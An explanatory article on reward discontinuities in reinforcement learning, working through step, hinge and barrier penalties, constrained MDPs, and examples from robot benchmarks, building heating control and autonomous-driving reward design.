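# Reward discontinuities at constraint boundaries and the behaviour they produce

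## What is a reward discontinuity?

A reward discontinuity is a jump in the reward a learning agent receives when some quantity crosses a limit. For example, a robot might lose ten points if it touches a forbidden strip of floor, however lightly. A program that tunes a machine might get a full bonus if the error is below a set value and no bonus if it is just above. Engineers write rules like these because they are short and easy to check. But training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour gets the most reward, and near a jump, a tiny change in behaviour can change the reward a lot.

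### Reinforcement learning, with one example

"Reward discontinuity" is a term from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program, or agent, acts on an environment in small time steps. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and gets a score (the reward). The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network.

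The running example is a wheeled robot from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot, called "Car", has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, and it must reach a goal circle on the floor. Some other circles are hazards. A hazard has no physical substance, so the car can drive straight through it, and only the training signal distinguishes it from the rest of the floor. In this example, a hazard lies between the car and the goal. The state contains the car's speed and its sensor readings of the goal and the hazard, and the action is a pair of commands to the wheels. The reward can be sparse, given only when the car reaches the goal, or dense, with small additional rewards for progress towards it.

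An episode is one run of the task. Its return is the sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in an episode. Many algorithms run batches of episodes and then nudge the network's parameters in the direction that seems to raise this average.

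### How a limit enters training

Let g be the distance in metres by which the car has entered the zone, calculated as the zone's radius minus the car's distance from the zone's centre. The value of g is negative outside the zone, positive inside it, and zero at the constraint boundary.

A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount K from the reward whenever g > 0 and nothing otherwise. With K = 10, a car loses 10 whether it is one millimetre inside the penalised region or at its centre. If the penalty applies at every time step, the total depends on how long the car stays inside, so a car that takes six steps to cross loses 60 and a faster one that takes three loses 30.

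A hinge penalty has the form w·max(0, g). With w = 10 per metre, the penalty is 0.01 for going one millimetre past the boundary and 5 for going half a metre past it. The penalty does not jump at the boundary, but its slope jumps from 0 to w. A hinge can be an exact penalty, meaning that a finite weight is enough to give the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. If each metre further into the zone earned the car 3 points by shortening its route, any w above 3 would keep it out as effectively as a ban. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies a hinge penalty to whole policies. Its convergence proof adds κ·max(0, V₁) to the quantity being minimised, where V₁ is positive for any policy that breaks the constraint.

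Barrier functions apply a penalty on the permitted side of the boundary. The usual one is logarithmic, and *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) gives its general form as a penalty of −η ln(−g), defined only for g < 0. If η = 1 and −g is a car's distance from the zone in metres, the penalty is zero at one metre, 2.3 at ten centimetres, 4.6 at one centimetre and 6.9 at one millimetre, and it grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. Beyond one metre, the formula gives a small bonus. As η shrinks, the solution approaches that of the constrained problem.

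In *IPO* (2019), Liu and colleagues place the barrier elsewhere, at the limit on the policy's expected total cost. The penalty is −ln(−x)/t, where x is the expected total cost minus the limit. It smoothly approximates a rule that imposes no penalty within the limit and an infinite penalty beyond it. A policy 0.01 below the limit receives a penalty of 0.23 when t = 20 and 0.09 when t = 50, so a larger t approximates the rule more closely. *CSPO* (2026) describes the drawback of a large t as steeper gradients near the boundary. Strictly, the slope at any fixed distance from the limit falls as t grows, and the steep part of the curve is confined to a thinner layer beside the limit.

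A designer can also omit the penalty and end the episode when g > 0. The car then loses all the reward it would still have collected. If it would have earned 1 point per step indefinitely, with γ = 0.99, crossing the line loses it 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points of discounted future reward. This jump is as large as most step penalties, though it appears nowhere in the reward function. Some designers also add a termination penalty, which is a one-off negative reward. The jump changes sign if the remaining rewards are negative, because ending the episode then spares the agent from them.

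*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which concerns robots that move and handle objects on the Moon, uses a graded version. A violation raises a termination probability δ, which scales the reward by a factor of 1 − δ. Penalties shrink by the same factor, so breaking the limit can improve the score. For example, a step with a task reward of 2 and a penalty of 3 for excessive motor power nets −1 when δ = 0 and −0.5 when δ = 0.5.

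The constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit out of the reward altogether. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the setting described above, on the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.) The agent receives two signals, a reward r and a cost c, and the task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value and d is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues recommend this form because nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe the agent may learn nothing. Their default cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other step. Without discounting, a limit of 25 then allows the car an average of 25 steps in the zone per episode.

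A common way to solve such a problem puts the penalty back into the reward by training the policy on r − λc. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below it. If the cost is all-or-nothing, r − λc contains a step penalty of height λ, which changes during training.

Whether a car satisfies a limit depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose one car spends 10 steps in the zone in every episode, while another stays out in nine episodes of ten and spends 100 steps there in the tenth. Both have an expected cost of 10, so both satisfy an expected-cost limit of 10. Mestres and colleagues also treat a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe set during an episode. If that probability may be at most 10%, only the second car passes. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024),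 list a stricter cost constraint, which requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. If the limit is again 10, only the first car passes.

Some methods track how much of the cost budget an episode has used and change the reward when the budget runs out. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Jiang and colleagues that subtracts the episode's whole accumulated cost, times a weight, from the reward at the step that exceeds the budget. The reward still jumps, but at a level of accumulated cost instead of at a physical boundary.

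A reward can also jump upward at a threshold. The agent receives a reward of B if some measured quantity m reaches a value τ, and nothing if it doesn't, as with the car's sparse goal reward. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes a reward with several jumps, used at the Proton Synchrotron, a CERN accelerator that prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider. The agent adjusts phases and voltages to reduce a loss, which measures how far the beam is from what the operators want. When the loss falls below a threshold, the agent receives +100 and the episode ends. Above the threshold, it receives a penalty at each step, which is constant within each band of loss values and smaller in bands closer to the target. It also receives a penalty of 5 whenever a setting leaves the permitted range. The reward therefore jumps at the threshold, between bands, and at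 the limits of the permitted range.

### Jumps, kinks and switches of policy

The reward, as a function of the car's position, has a jump under a step penalty and a kink under a hinge penalty. People also call an abrupt change in the best policy a discontinuity, and this can happen even when the reward is smooth.

Suppose the direct route through the zone returns 10 points minus a total penalty P, and the detour returns 8. At P = 1.99, the best policy drives through the zone and earns 8.01 points. At P = 2.01, it takes the detour and earns 8. The best route switches even though the achievable return changes by only 0.01, and this happens whether P comes from a step, a hinge or a gentle curve.

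Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved a general version of this for rewards that are themselves continuous. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of acting optimally changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. The best action, however, can change abruptly. Where two actions tie, Xu raises the value of one by ε and derives the reward function that would produce the new values, which differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ). However small ε is, the favoured action is now the only best one, so an optimal policy that used to choose the other must switch. If the best action is unique in every state, and remains so for all nearby reward functions, the policy does change continuously.

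A jump in the reward doesn't necessarily change the best policy, either. For example, if the best policy was already for the car to go around, it stays the same when K rises from 50 to 60.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xu points out that every reward function on a finite set of token sequences is continuous in the formal sense. For a language model, a jump in reward is therefore meaningful only with respect to some measured quantity, such as the length of an answer or its score on a test.

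### Why expected return can be smooth anyway

Training works on averages, and averaging over random outcomes smooths out a jump in the reward. Suppose the car aims to stop θ metres past the boundary (negative if short of it), and random wheel slip shifts the actual stopping point with a standard deviation of σ. The penalty on any single run is 0 or K, but the average penalty is K times the probability of stopping past the boundary. This equals K·Φ(θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth S-shaped curve. With K = 10 and σ = 5 cm, the average penalty is 0.23 if the car aims 10 cm short of the boundary, 1.6 if it aims 5 cm short, 5 if it aims exactly at the boundary, and 8.4 if it aims 5 cm past it.

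*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses the same step-plus-noise example and gives a general result. With Gaussian noise on the actions, the expected cost is differentiable in the policy's parameters even where the costs or the physics are not. This assumes a smooth policy and costs that grow no faster than a polynomial. A logarithmic barrier on the car's position violates the second assumption, because noise will sometimes carry the car over the line, where the penalty is infinite, so the expected cost is infinite too. A barrier on expected cost, as in *IPO*, avoids this as long as the policy's expected cost stays below the limit.

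The more noise there is, the smoother the average penalty. Its slope at the boundary is K/(σ√(2π)), which is about 80 points per metre for σ = 5 cm and about 400 for σ = 1 cm. Much of the noise in training comes from the policy trying slightly random actions. If that randomness shrinks as training goes on, the curve steepens back towards the original step.

A smooth curve can still have more than one peak. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better. Suppose a car is rewarded only for reaching the goal and has learned to park just short of the penalty zone. Creeping forward brings the penalty, and turning or moving slightly sideways earns nothing. Driving around the zone would earn the reward, but the car would have to change many actions in a row, and the first few changes bring no reward. Suh and colleagues note that noise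 can also help here, since it smooths away small local optima and lets some trials escape from flat regions. This works only over distances that the noise can cover.

### How common the jumps are

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, with five types of constraint, for methods that must respect a cost limit. The table groups the hazards by how they assign cost to the agent, since their formulas differ.

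| Constraint | Cost at each time step | At the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard: solid obstacle | fixed amount on contact | jump |
| Hazard: cylinder the robot can pass through | grows from zero at the edge towards the centre | kink |
| Hazard: cube the robot can pass through | fixed amount anywhere inside | jump |
| Velocity | fixed amount above the speed limit | jump |
| Contact | fixed amount for each restricted foot on the floor | jump |
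| Boundary | fixed amount outside the permitted region | jump |
| Height | proportional to the excess above the maximum height | kink |

On the easiest level of the speed task, the humanoid robot's limit is 1.41 metres per second. It incurs no cost at 1.40 and the full cost at 1.42, which is the same cost it would incur at 3. Tomilin and colleagues also supply a hinge version of this cost, but the all-or-nothing version is the default. In their walking task with hazard zones along the path, the cost formula squares the depth of each misstep, which removes even the kink at the edge of a zone, but it also adds a fixed cost for falling over. Of the eight tasks, only the one with the height limit has a cost formula with no all-or-nothing term. Even in that task, the episode ends if the humanoid's torso leaves the range between 1 and 2 metres, so crouching too low still causes a discontinuity.

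## Why does the best policy sit at the boundary, and when does it cross?

A limit changes the best policy only if the agent could earn more by breaking it. The car in the running example could, because its shortest route to the goal leads through the hazard. In such cases, the best policy that respects the limit usually lies at the limit, or as near to it as noise allows. Whether breaking the limit would still earn more after the penalty depends on the penalty's size and shape.

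### The best position under a step penalty

Suppose the car drives along a straight track, earns one point per metre, and reaches a penalty zone at the 1-metre mark. It aims to stop at x metres, but wheel slip shifts the actual stopping point by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Stopping past the mark incurs a step penalty P. Without slip, the best choice is x = 1, because the reward rises until the mark and the penalty applies just past it.

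With slip, the expected return is

J(x) = x − P·Φ(z), where z = (x − 1)/s

and Φ(z) is the probability of stopping past the mark. The slope of J is 1 − (P/s)·φ(z), where φ is the normal density, or bell curve. The 1 is what the car gains per extra metre, and (P/s)·φ(z) is how fast the expected penalty grows. With P = 10 and s = 0.05, the expected penalty grows by only 0.03 points per metre at x = 0.80, so the car should keep going. At x = 0.90 it grows by 10.8 points per metre, so the car has gone too far. The best position is where gain and loss balance:

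φ(z) = s/P, which gives x = 1 − s·√(2 ln(P/(s√(2π)))).

For P = 10 and s = 0.05, the solution is z = −2.96. The car aims for 0.852 metres, and 0.15% of runs end in the zone. If better tyres cut the slip to s = 0.01, the best aim moves up to 0.965 metres and only 0.03% of runs end in the zone. The car aims closer to the zone when it slips less, because the extra distance earns points and now carries less risk.

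With s = 0.05, raising the penalty P from 10 to 100 moves the car's best aim back only from 0.852 to 0.817 metres. The change is small because P enters the formula only through the square root of a logarithm.

### When the penalty becomes a price

Suppose the track extends to 2 metres and P = 0.5, with s = 0.05 as before. The condition φ(z) = s/P has two solutions, z = −1.66 and z = +1.66. The first is a local maximum at x = 0.917, with an expected return of 0.89. The second is a local minimum at x = 1.083, with an expected return of 0.61. Beyond this minimum the car has almost certainly incurred the penalty already, so each further metre adds a full point to the return. The return keeps rising until x = 2, where it reaches 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so x = 2 is the best policy overall.

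The car now does better by crossing, because it loses 0.5 points and gains access to a metre of track worth 1 point. With this much slip, crossing is the better choice for any penalty P below about 1.125. Without slip, the threshold would be exactly 1, the value of the track beyond the mark. Slip raises the threshold because a car that stays out of the zone must give up some distance as a precaution, which makes staying out worth less.

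A car that learns by small adjustments may never discover that it can do better by crossing the boundary. From 0.917 metres, it would have to try a position beyond 1.39 metres to find a higher return. But a car that begins training at 1.2 metres improves its return with every small step forward until it reaches the end of the track.

This happens even when the penalty is far too large for crossing to be worthwhile. With P = 10, the trough lies at 1.148 metres. Past it, small steps forward still improve the expected return, from −8.8 at 1.2 metres to −8 at 2 metres. The car would do much better at 0.852 metres, where the expected return is 0.84, but a large step penalty creates no slope past the trough that would lead it back.

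At the other extreme, if P is less than s√(2π), or 0.125 here, the expected penalty never grows as fast as the reward. There is then no local optimum in front of the mark, so the car does best to drive on from any starting point.

### The same track with a hinge penalty

A hinge penalty subtracts w points for each metre past the mark. The slope of the expected return is then 1 − w·Φ(z), so the best position satisfies Φ(z) = 1/w. Since Φ(z) is the probability of a violation, the best policy breaks the limit in a fraction 1/w of runs, regardless of how much the wheels slip. That is 10% of runs when w = 10 and 50% when w = 2.

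| Penalty | Slip s (metres) | Best aim x (metres) | Runs ending past the mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step, P = 10 | 0.10 | 0.728 | 0.33% |
| Step, P = 10 | 0.05 | 0.852 | 0.15% |
| Step, P = 10 | 0.01 | 0.965 | 0.03% |
| Step, P = 100 | 0.05 | 0.817 | 0.01% |
| Hinge, w = 10 | 0.05 | 0.936 | 10% |
| Hinge, w = 10 | 0.01 | 0.987 | 10% |
| Hinge, w = 2 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 50% |

The car breaks the limit much more often under the hinge penalty than under the step penalty, but its violations are small. With w = 10 and s = 0.05, the average overshoot is about 2 millimetres, counting runs without a violation as zero. The hinge would need a weight of about 650 to bring violations down to the step penalty's rate of 0.15%. The hinge describes the damage better if damage grows with distance past the mark, while the step penalty is better if a millimetre does as much damage as a metre.

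The hinge penalty also differs from the step penalty far beyond the mark. At 1.5 metres with w = 10, each further metre earns 1 point and loses 10, so reward rises towards the boundary from anywhere on the track, with one optimum and no trough. Violation is worth the penalty only if the weight is too low. With w below 1, each metre past the mark earns more than the penalty deducts, and the car drives to the end. The designer of a hinge must therefore know the most that one metre of violation could earn, rather than the most that any violation could earn in total, as a step penalty requires.

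### Exact penalties

Without slip, a hinge of weight 2 is an exact penalty on this track because it puts the car at x = 1, as a ban would. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

The weight has to exceed the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, which is the rate at which the best permitted return rises as the limit is loosened. Moving the mark from 1 metre to 1.1 metres would earn the car another 0.1 points, so the multiplier is 1 and any weight above 1 is enough.

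*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, gives a short proof for several constraints at once. For a single constraint, the proof assumes that a violation of size g can raise the return above the best permitted one by at most λg, where λ is the multiplier. The hinge penalty subtracts wg. If w is greater than λ, any policy that violates the constraint scores lower than the best permitted policy. Policies without violations incur no penalty, so the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions.

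The assumption fails if a large violation earns disproportionately more than a small one. Suppose a bonus of 5 points lies half a metre inside the zone. The multiplier at the mark is still 1, but with w = 2 the car scores more by driving in to collect the bonus. Convex problems exclude such cases because the gain per metre never increases as the violation grows. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) states the exactness theorem for convex problems.

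Without slip, the kink in the hinge keeps the best position at the mark. A quadratic penalty past the mark, c·(x − 1)², has zero slope at the mark, so a small step across adds almost no penalty. The best position becomes 1 + 1/(2c), which is 5 centimetres too far for c = 10 and half a centimetre for c = 100. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* notes that practitioners often use quadratic penalties because they are simple, despite important disadvantages, and that the kinks of exact penalties can complicate the optimisation.

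Exact penalties are common in model predictive control, where a controller uses a model to plan ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Engineers often replace hard limits with penalties because a disturbance can push the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the limits, but a penalised problem still has a solution. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives the condition that the penalty weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all the states in question. With a large enough weight, the plan breaks a limit only if no permitted plan exists. The largest multiplier is difficult to compute directly, but for a simplified version of the problem the designer can get a cautious estimate by solving a finite number of linear programs.

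That last condition explains why half the runs on the track violate the limit at w = 2. Normally distributed slip has no upper bound, so no position keeps every run out of the zone. A ban on all violations therefore has no solution that the penalty could reproduce, so the weight determines how often runs violate the limit instead.

### Comfort limits in buildings and cars

Heating is a clean test because comfort limits are easy to state and energy has an obvious cost. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. The permitted temperatures lay in a band around 22.5 °C, which was narrower when the family was at home. They measured discomfort in Kelvin-hours. One Kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the band, or half an hour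 spent two degrees outside it, so the penalty is a hinge function, which is zero inside the band and rises linearly outside it.

The study compared two formulations of the same task. In the soft one, the controller minimised energy plus w times the discomfort, with w set to twelve values from 0.02 to 2. The hard one required zero discomfort. The study tested both with model predictive control and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. This separated the effect of the formulation from that of the algorithm, which earlier comparisons had mixed together.

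Some episodes began outside the band, so no controller could achieve zero discomfort. The hard formulation therefore also amounted to a large weight. Liebeskind and colleagues set the predictive controller's weight to 1,000, above the exact-penalty threshold, relying on a result from Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). In the learning algorithms, a Lagrange multiplier rose whenever discomfort exceeded zero, could never fall, and reached its cap of 100 in every run.

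The table shows the results for 14-day test episodes, with the soft formulation at its largest weight, w = 2.

| Algorithm | Energy, soft (kWh/m²) | Energy, hard (kWh/m²) | Discomfort, soft (Kelvin-hours) | Discomfort, hard (Kelvin-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive control | 2.16 | 2.30 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 2.81 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 2.76 | 14.3 | 12.7 |

Switching from the soft to the hard formulation raised energy use by 7% for predictive control and by 30% to 33% for the learning algorithms. At w = 2, energy use differed by at most 2% among the three algorithms. The formulation of the limit therefore affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did, although the predictive controller produced about half as much discomfort as the other two.

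Here too, the weight sets how much extra electricity is worth using to avoid discomfort. In the study's units, w = 2 penalises one Kelvin-hour of discomfort as much as 8 kWh of electricity for the whole house. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding another Kelvin-hour took only about 0.1 to 0.6 kWh, so a higher weight brought large gains in comfort. Moving from w = 2 to the hard formulation took about 13 kWh per Kelvin-hour avoided with predictive control, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG. All three figures are above 8 kWh, so removing this last discomfort would have lowered the reward of a controller trained at w = 2.

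However, the figures for the learning algorithms overstate how much energy comfort requires. The hard predictive controller used less energy than either algorithm and caused less discomfort. It also had more information, including exact forecasts of the heat given off inside the house.

At the lowest weights, the best policy was to leave the heating off and cross the limit. Discomfort was then 2,390 Kelvin-hours per episode, an average of about seven degrees outside the band for two weeks. The predictive controller began to heat only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, partly because it planned just 24 hours ahead and gave no value to heat that would remain in the floor after that. These results are from one simulated house in one climate, so the weights themselves will not carry over to other buildings.

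An earlier study, *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022), shows the effect of noise. The researchers trained agents to heat and cool a bedroom in a simulation built from more than three years of measurements in a Swiss apartment. At night the temperature had to stay between 23 and 24 °C. The reward included a hinge penalty for leaving this band and a penalty for power use, with 1 kW penalised as much as half a degree of violation. The researchers added random noise to the temperature measurements.

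The agents tended to heat or cool slightly more than necessary, which kept the temperature away from the limits. Di Natale and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which could push a measurement out of the band and bring a penalty. They also computed the best plan for a controller that knew the noise and the weather in advance. That plan used just enough energy to hold the temperature exactly at the limit, unless it had to allow for something like later heat from the sun.

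This matches the track example, where the car stops at the mark if nothing is random and short of it otherwise. The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the ideal plan was also made with perfect knowledge of the weather. Still, the agents came close to the ideal plan in other respects, with roughly the same energy use and a little over 20% more comfort violations.

Di Natale and colleagues also varied the energy penalty. The agents found sensible compromises when it was between one-sixteenth and twice its original size. At four times the original they used very little energy, and at eight times they learned never to heat or cool. As in the Brussels house, once the penalty for discomfort was small enough relative to the energy penalty, the best available policy was to give up comfort.

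Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, used a step penalty. Their agent lost 1 point at each time step when the temperature the occupant felt was outside 24 ± 1 °C. It also lost points for energy use, equal to the power in watts divided by 30,000. By their calculation, this made an extra percentage point of time in comfort worth 300 watts.

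Under this rule, a cabin at 26 °C is as bad as one at 45 °C, so cooling a hot cabin by ten degrees brings no reward until the temperature enters the band. The agent still learned to cool it, because its decisions took account of rewards many steps later. Brusey and colleagues note, however, that from very hot or cold starting points an agent might need more than the 500 steps of an episode to reach comfort. Every policy then looks equally bad, and the step penalty gives the agent no reason to use energy.

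In 200 simulated test scenarios with random starting temperatures, the agent kept the cabin comfortable 67% of the time and used 0.77 kW on average. The best hand-written controller kept it comfortable 55% of the time and used 0.88 kW. Brusey and colleagues then retrained the agent with divisors from 1,000 to about 32,000, which made one percentage point of comfort worth from 10 to 316 watts. Comfort and energy use mostly rose together as the divisor grew, though a few of the trained policies fell short of the trend.

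### What a collision costs in driving rewards

In driving, the reward determines how much crash risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent earns A points for arriving, loses K for colliding, and gets nothing for staying parked. If the probability of a collision is q, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked when (1 − q)A > qK, or q < A/(A + K).

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, a trip has a higher expected reward than staying parked unless the chance of hitting a vehicle is above 71%, or the chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is above 62%. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision,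 which puts the threshold at 67%.

A car that can arrive safely earns more by doing so, so these thresholds don't mean that the trained cars crash on most trips. The reward values matter when driving more safely reduces the reward for speed and progress. With 25 points for arriving and −10 for hitting a vehicle, lowering the chance of a collision by one percentage point is worth 0.35 points. A more careful manoeuvre that achieves this but gives up 0.4 points for speed and progress lowers the expected return.

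Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to published research. They reviewed 19 papers and worked out the reward functions of ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the higher score to the crash. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

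One of the rewards they list, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, gives a car points for speed every tenth of a second, up to 5 points at 5 metres per second, and subtracts 10 for a collision. A collision therefore cancels only two-tenths of a second of driving at that speed, so a car that drives for half a trip and then crashes scores far higher than one that never moves.

The other two rewards rank staying parked above crashing, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much crash risk each one allows. They found the mix of successful trips and crashes that would score the same as not driving, and converted it to kilometres per collision. If a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip +10, the break-even point is one success for every three crashes. With trips of 1 kilometre, and crashes halfway through on average, that is one collision every 0.83 kilometres.

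None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashed at 2,000 times the rate estimated for such a driver would have scored as well as a parked one. That estimate is rough, but only an enormous error would change this conclusion.

One argument for low collision penalties is that an untrained agent crashes often. If each crash carries a large penalty, the agent may correctly learn not to drive and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward would then reflect the risk that people actually accept, and the agent could still learn early in training.

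A fixed collision penalty also fails when the alternative to a collision is a long wait. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) discusses a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but if the reward function penalises lost time, the car loses more reward through a long enough wait than through a collision. Chen and colleagues' reward function subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second, so after ten seconds of waiting the car has lost as much reward as it would by hitting the obstacle.

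The review also criticises rewards that penalise only the collision itself. A drive that misses another car by a few centimetres gets the same safety score, zero, as one that keeps a wide distance. On the track, neither stopping at 0.999 metres nor stopping at 0.5 is penalised. The expected return does differ between close and distant driving, because a car that often comes close will sometimes collide. But the agent learns this only from the collisions, and when these are rare it has few examples to learn from. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend keeping the collision penalty and adding a graded one that rises with risk, for example as the time to a possible collision shrinks.

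A graded penalty can reintroduce jumps. One baseline in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses distance bands to penalise closeness to other vehicles. As the distance measure falls to 0.5, the penalty jumps from 0 to 0.5, and at 0.2 it jumps again, from 0.8 to 2.4. An agent that gains from driving close therefore has a reason to stay just outside one of these thresholds.

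*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) tested a smoother reward by training simulated cars to cross intersections without traffic lights. All the rewards penalised collisions, but the full reward also included a risk penalty that grew as the car came closer to a vehicle or obstacle than was safe at its speed. In the lightest traffic, cars collided in 42.5% of episodes when the reward covered only progress, traffic rules and the final outcome. Adding terms for driving style and comfort reduced this to 35.5%, and adding the risk penalty reduced it to 19.6%. In the densest traffic, the three rates were 61.9%, 62.7% and 38.8%.

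Adding the risk term to the reward also made the car leave the road more often, in 7.3% of episodes rather than 0.2% in light traffic and in 12.8% rather than none in dense traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues see this as a trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the trip. A likely reason is that only vehicles and obstacles had a strong graded penalty around them. The edge of the road had a step penalty and a mild penalty for straying from the centre of the lane, so a car avoiding traffic was penalised little for drifting towards the edge until it crossed. Even so, the car completed more trips with the risk term than without it, 73.1% against 64.0% in light traffic and 48.4% against 36.3% in dense traffic.

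## What does a jump in reward do to a learning algorithm?

On the track with a 10-point penalty, a car that began training past the mark never found the much better position short of the mark. The policy an algorithm finds depends on how it calculates the direction of each change, and a jump in the reward can disrupt that calculation in several ways.

### Estimating a slope across a jump

Many algorithms follow the policy gradient, which is the slope of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters. On the track, the only parameter is the aim x. In a single run without noise, the step penalty contributes nothing to this slope because it is constant on each side of the mark, at 0 before it and 10 after it. The penalty therefore provides no gradient to steer the car away from the mark as it approaches, or back towards it once it has passed.

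Sampling avoids this problem. Suppose the randomness now comes from the policy itself, which adds a random deviation w with standard deviation σ to its aim. The algorithm multiplies each run's return by w/σ² and averages the results over many runs. In practice, it first subtracts a baseline from the return, such as the return of a run without noise. Only runs with a large forward deviation incur the penalty, so the average is negative and the car learns to aim further back. With σ = 5 cm and an aim 5 cm short of the mark, 16% of runs end in the zone and the penalty contributes an average slope of −48 points per metre. Suh and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct on average even when the reward or the physics jumps.

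However, the estimate is noisy, and it gets noisier as the deviations shrink, because the factor w/σ² has a typical size of 1/σ. With a smooth reward, smaller deviations also change the return less, which cancels the growth in this factor. A step penalty stays at 10 however small the deviation that triggered it, so the growth is not cancelled.

When σ = 5 cm, the best aim is 0.852 metres. At that aim, the penalty contributes a slope of −1 on average, which balances the +1 from progress, but its contribution in a single run has a standard deviation of about 26. The algorithm needs about 650 runs to reduce the error in its average to the size of the slope it is estimating. When σ = 1 cm, the best aim is 0.965 metres, the standard deviation is 61, and the algorithm needs about 3,700 runs.

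In a batch of 100 runs at 0.852 metres, there is an 86% chance that no run crosses the mark. When none does, the estimated slope is about +1 and the car moves forward. When one does, the estimate drops to about −5 or lower and the car moves back sharply. A small learning rate averages out these swings, while a large one keeps the car lurching back and forth in front of the mark.

Noise can also hide a good policy. Suppose the car earns a bonus of 10 for stopping within a strip 2 cm wide. With σ = 5 cm, even perfect aim hits the strip in only 16% of runs, so the peak in the expected return is 1.6 points high instead of 10. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) reports this problem in tasks such as controlling a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, where the return has a narrow spike around the best policy and averaging over the noise filters it out.

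### Gradients through a simulator

Some physics simulators can also calculate the derivative of a run's outcome with respect to the policy's parameters. An algorithm can average these derivatives instead of multiplying returns by deviations, and for smooth problems this often takes fewer runs. The method fails at a step because each run's penalty is a constant, either 0 or 10, so its derivative is zero. On the track, the slope is therefore exactly +1 in every run, and the car learns to drive through the mark to the end, where it scores −8.

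More runs don't correct the error, because they all give the same wrong slope. In Suh and colleagues' step example, the simulator's estimate of the slope has zero variance but is still wrong.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the estimate correct on average but still not usable. If the penalty rises from 0 to 10 over one millimetre, its slope inside the ramp is −10,000 points per metre. A car aiming for 0.852 metres with σ = 5 cm stops inside the ramp about once in 10,000 runs. These runs contribute the correct average of −1, but nearly every batch contains none of them, so its estimate leaves out the penalty. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The sampled estimate does better here because it uses every run that ends past the mark, about one in 650.

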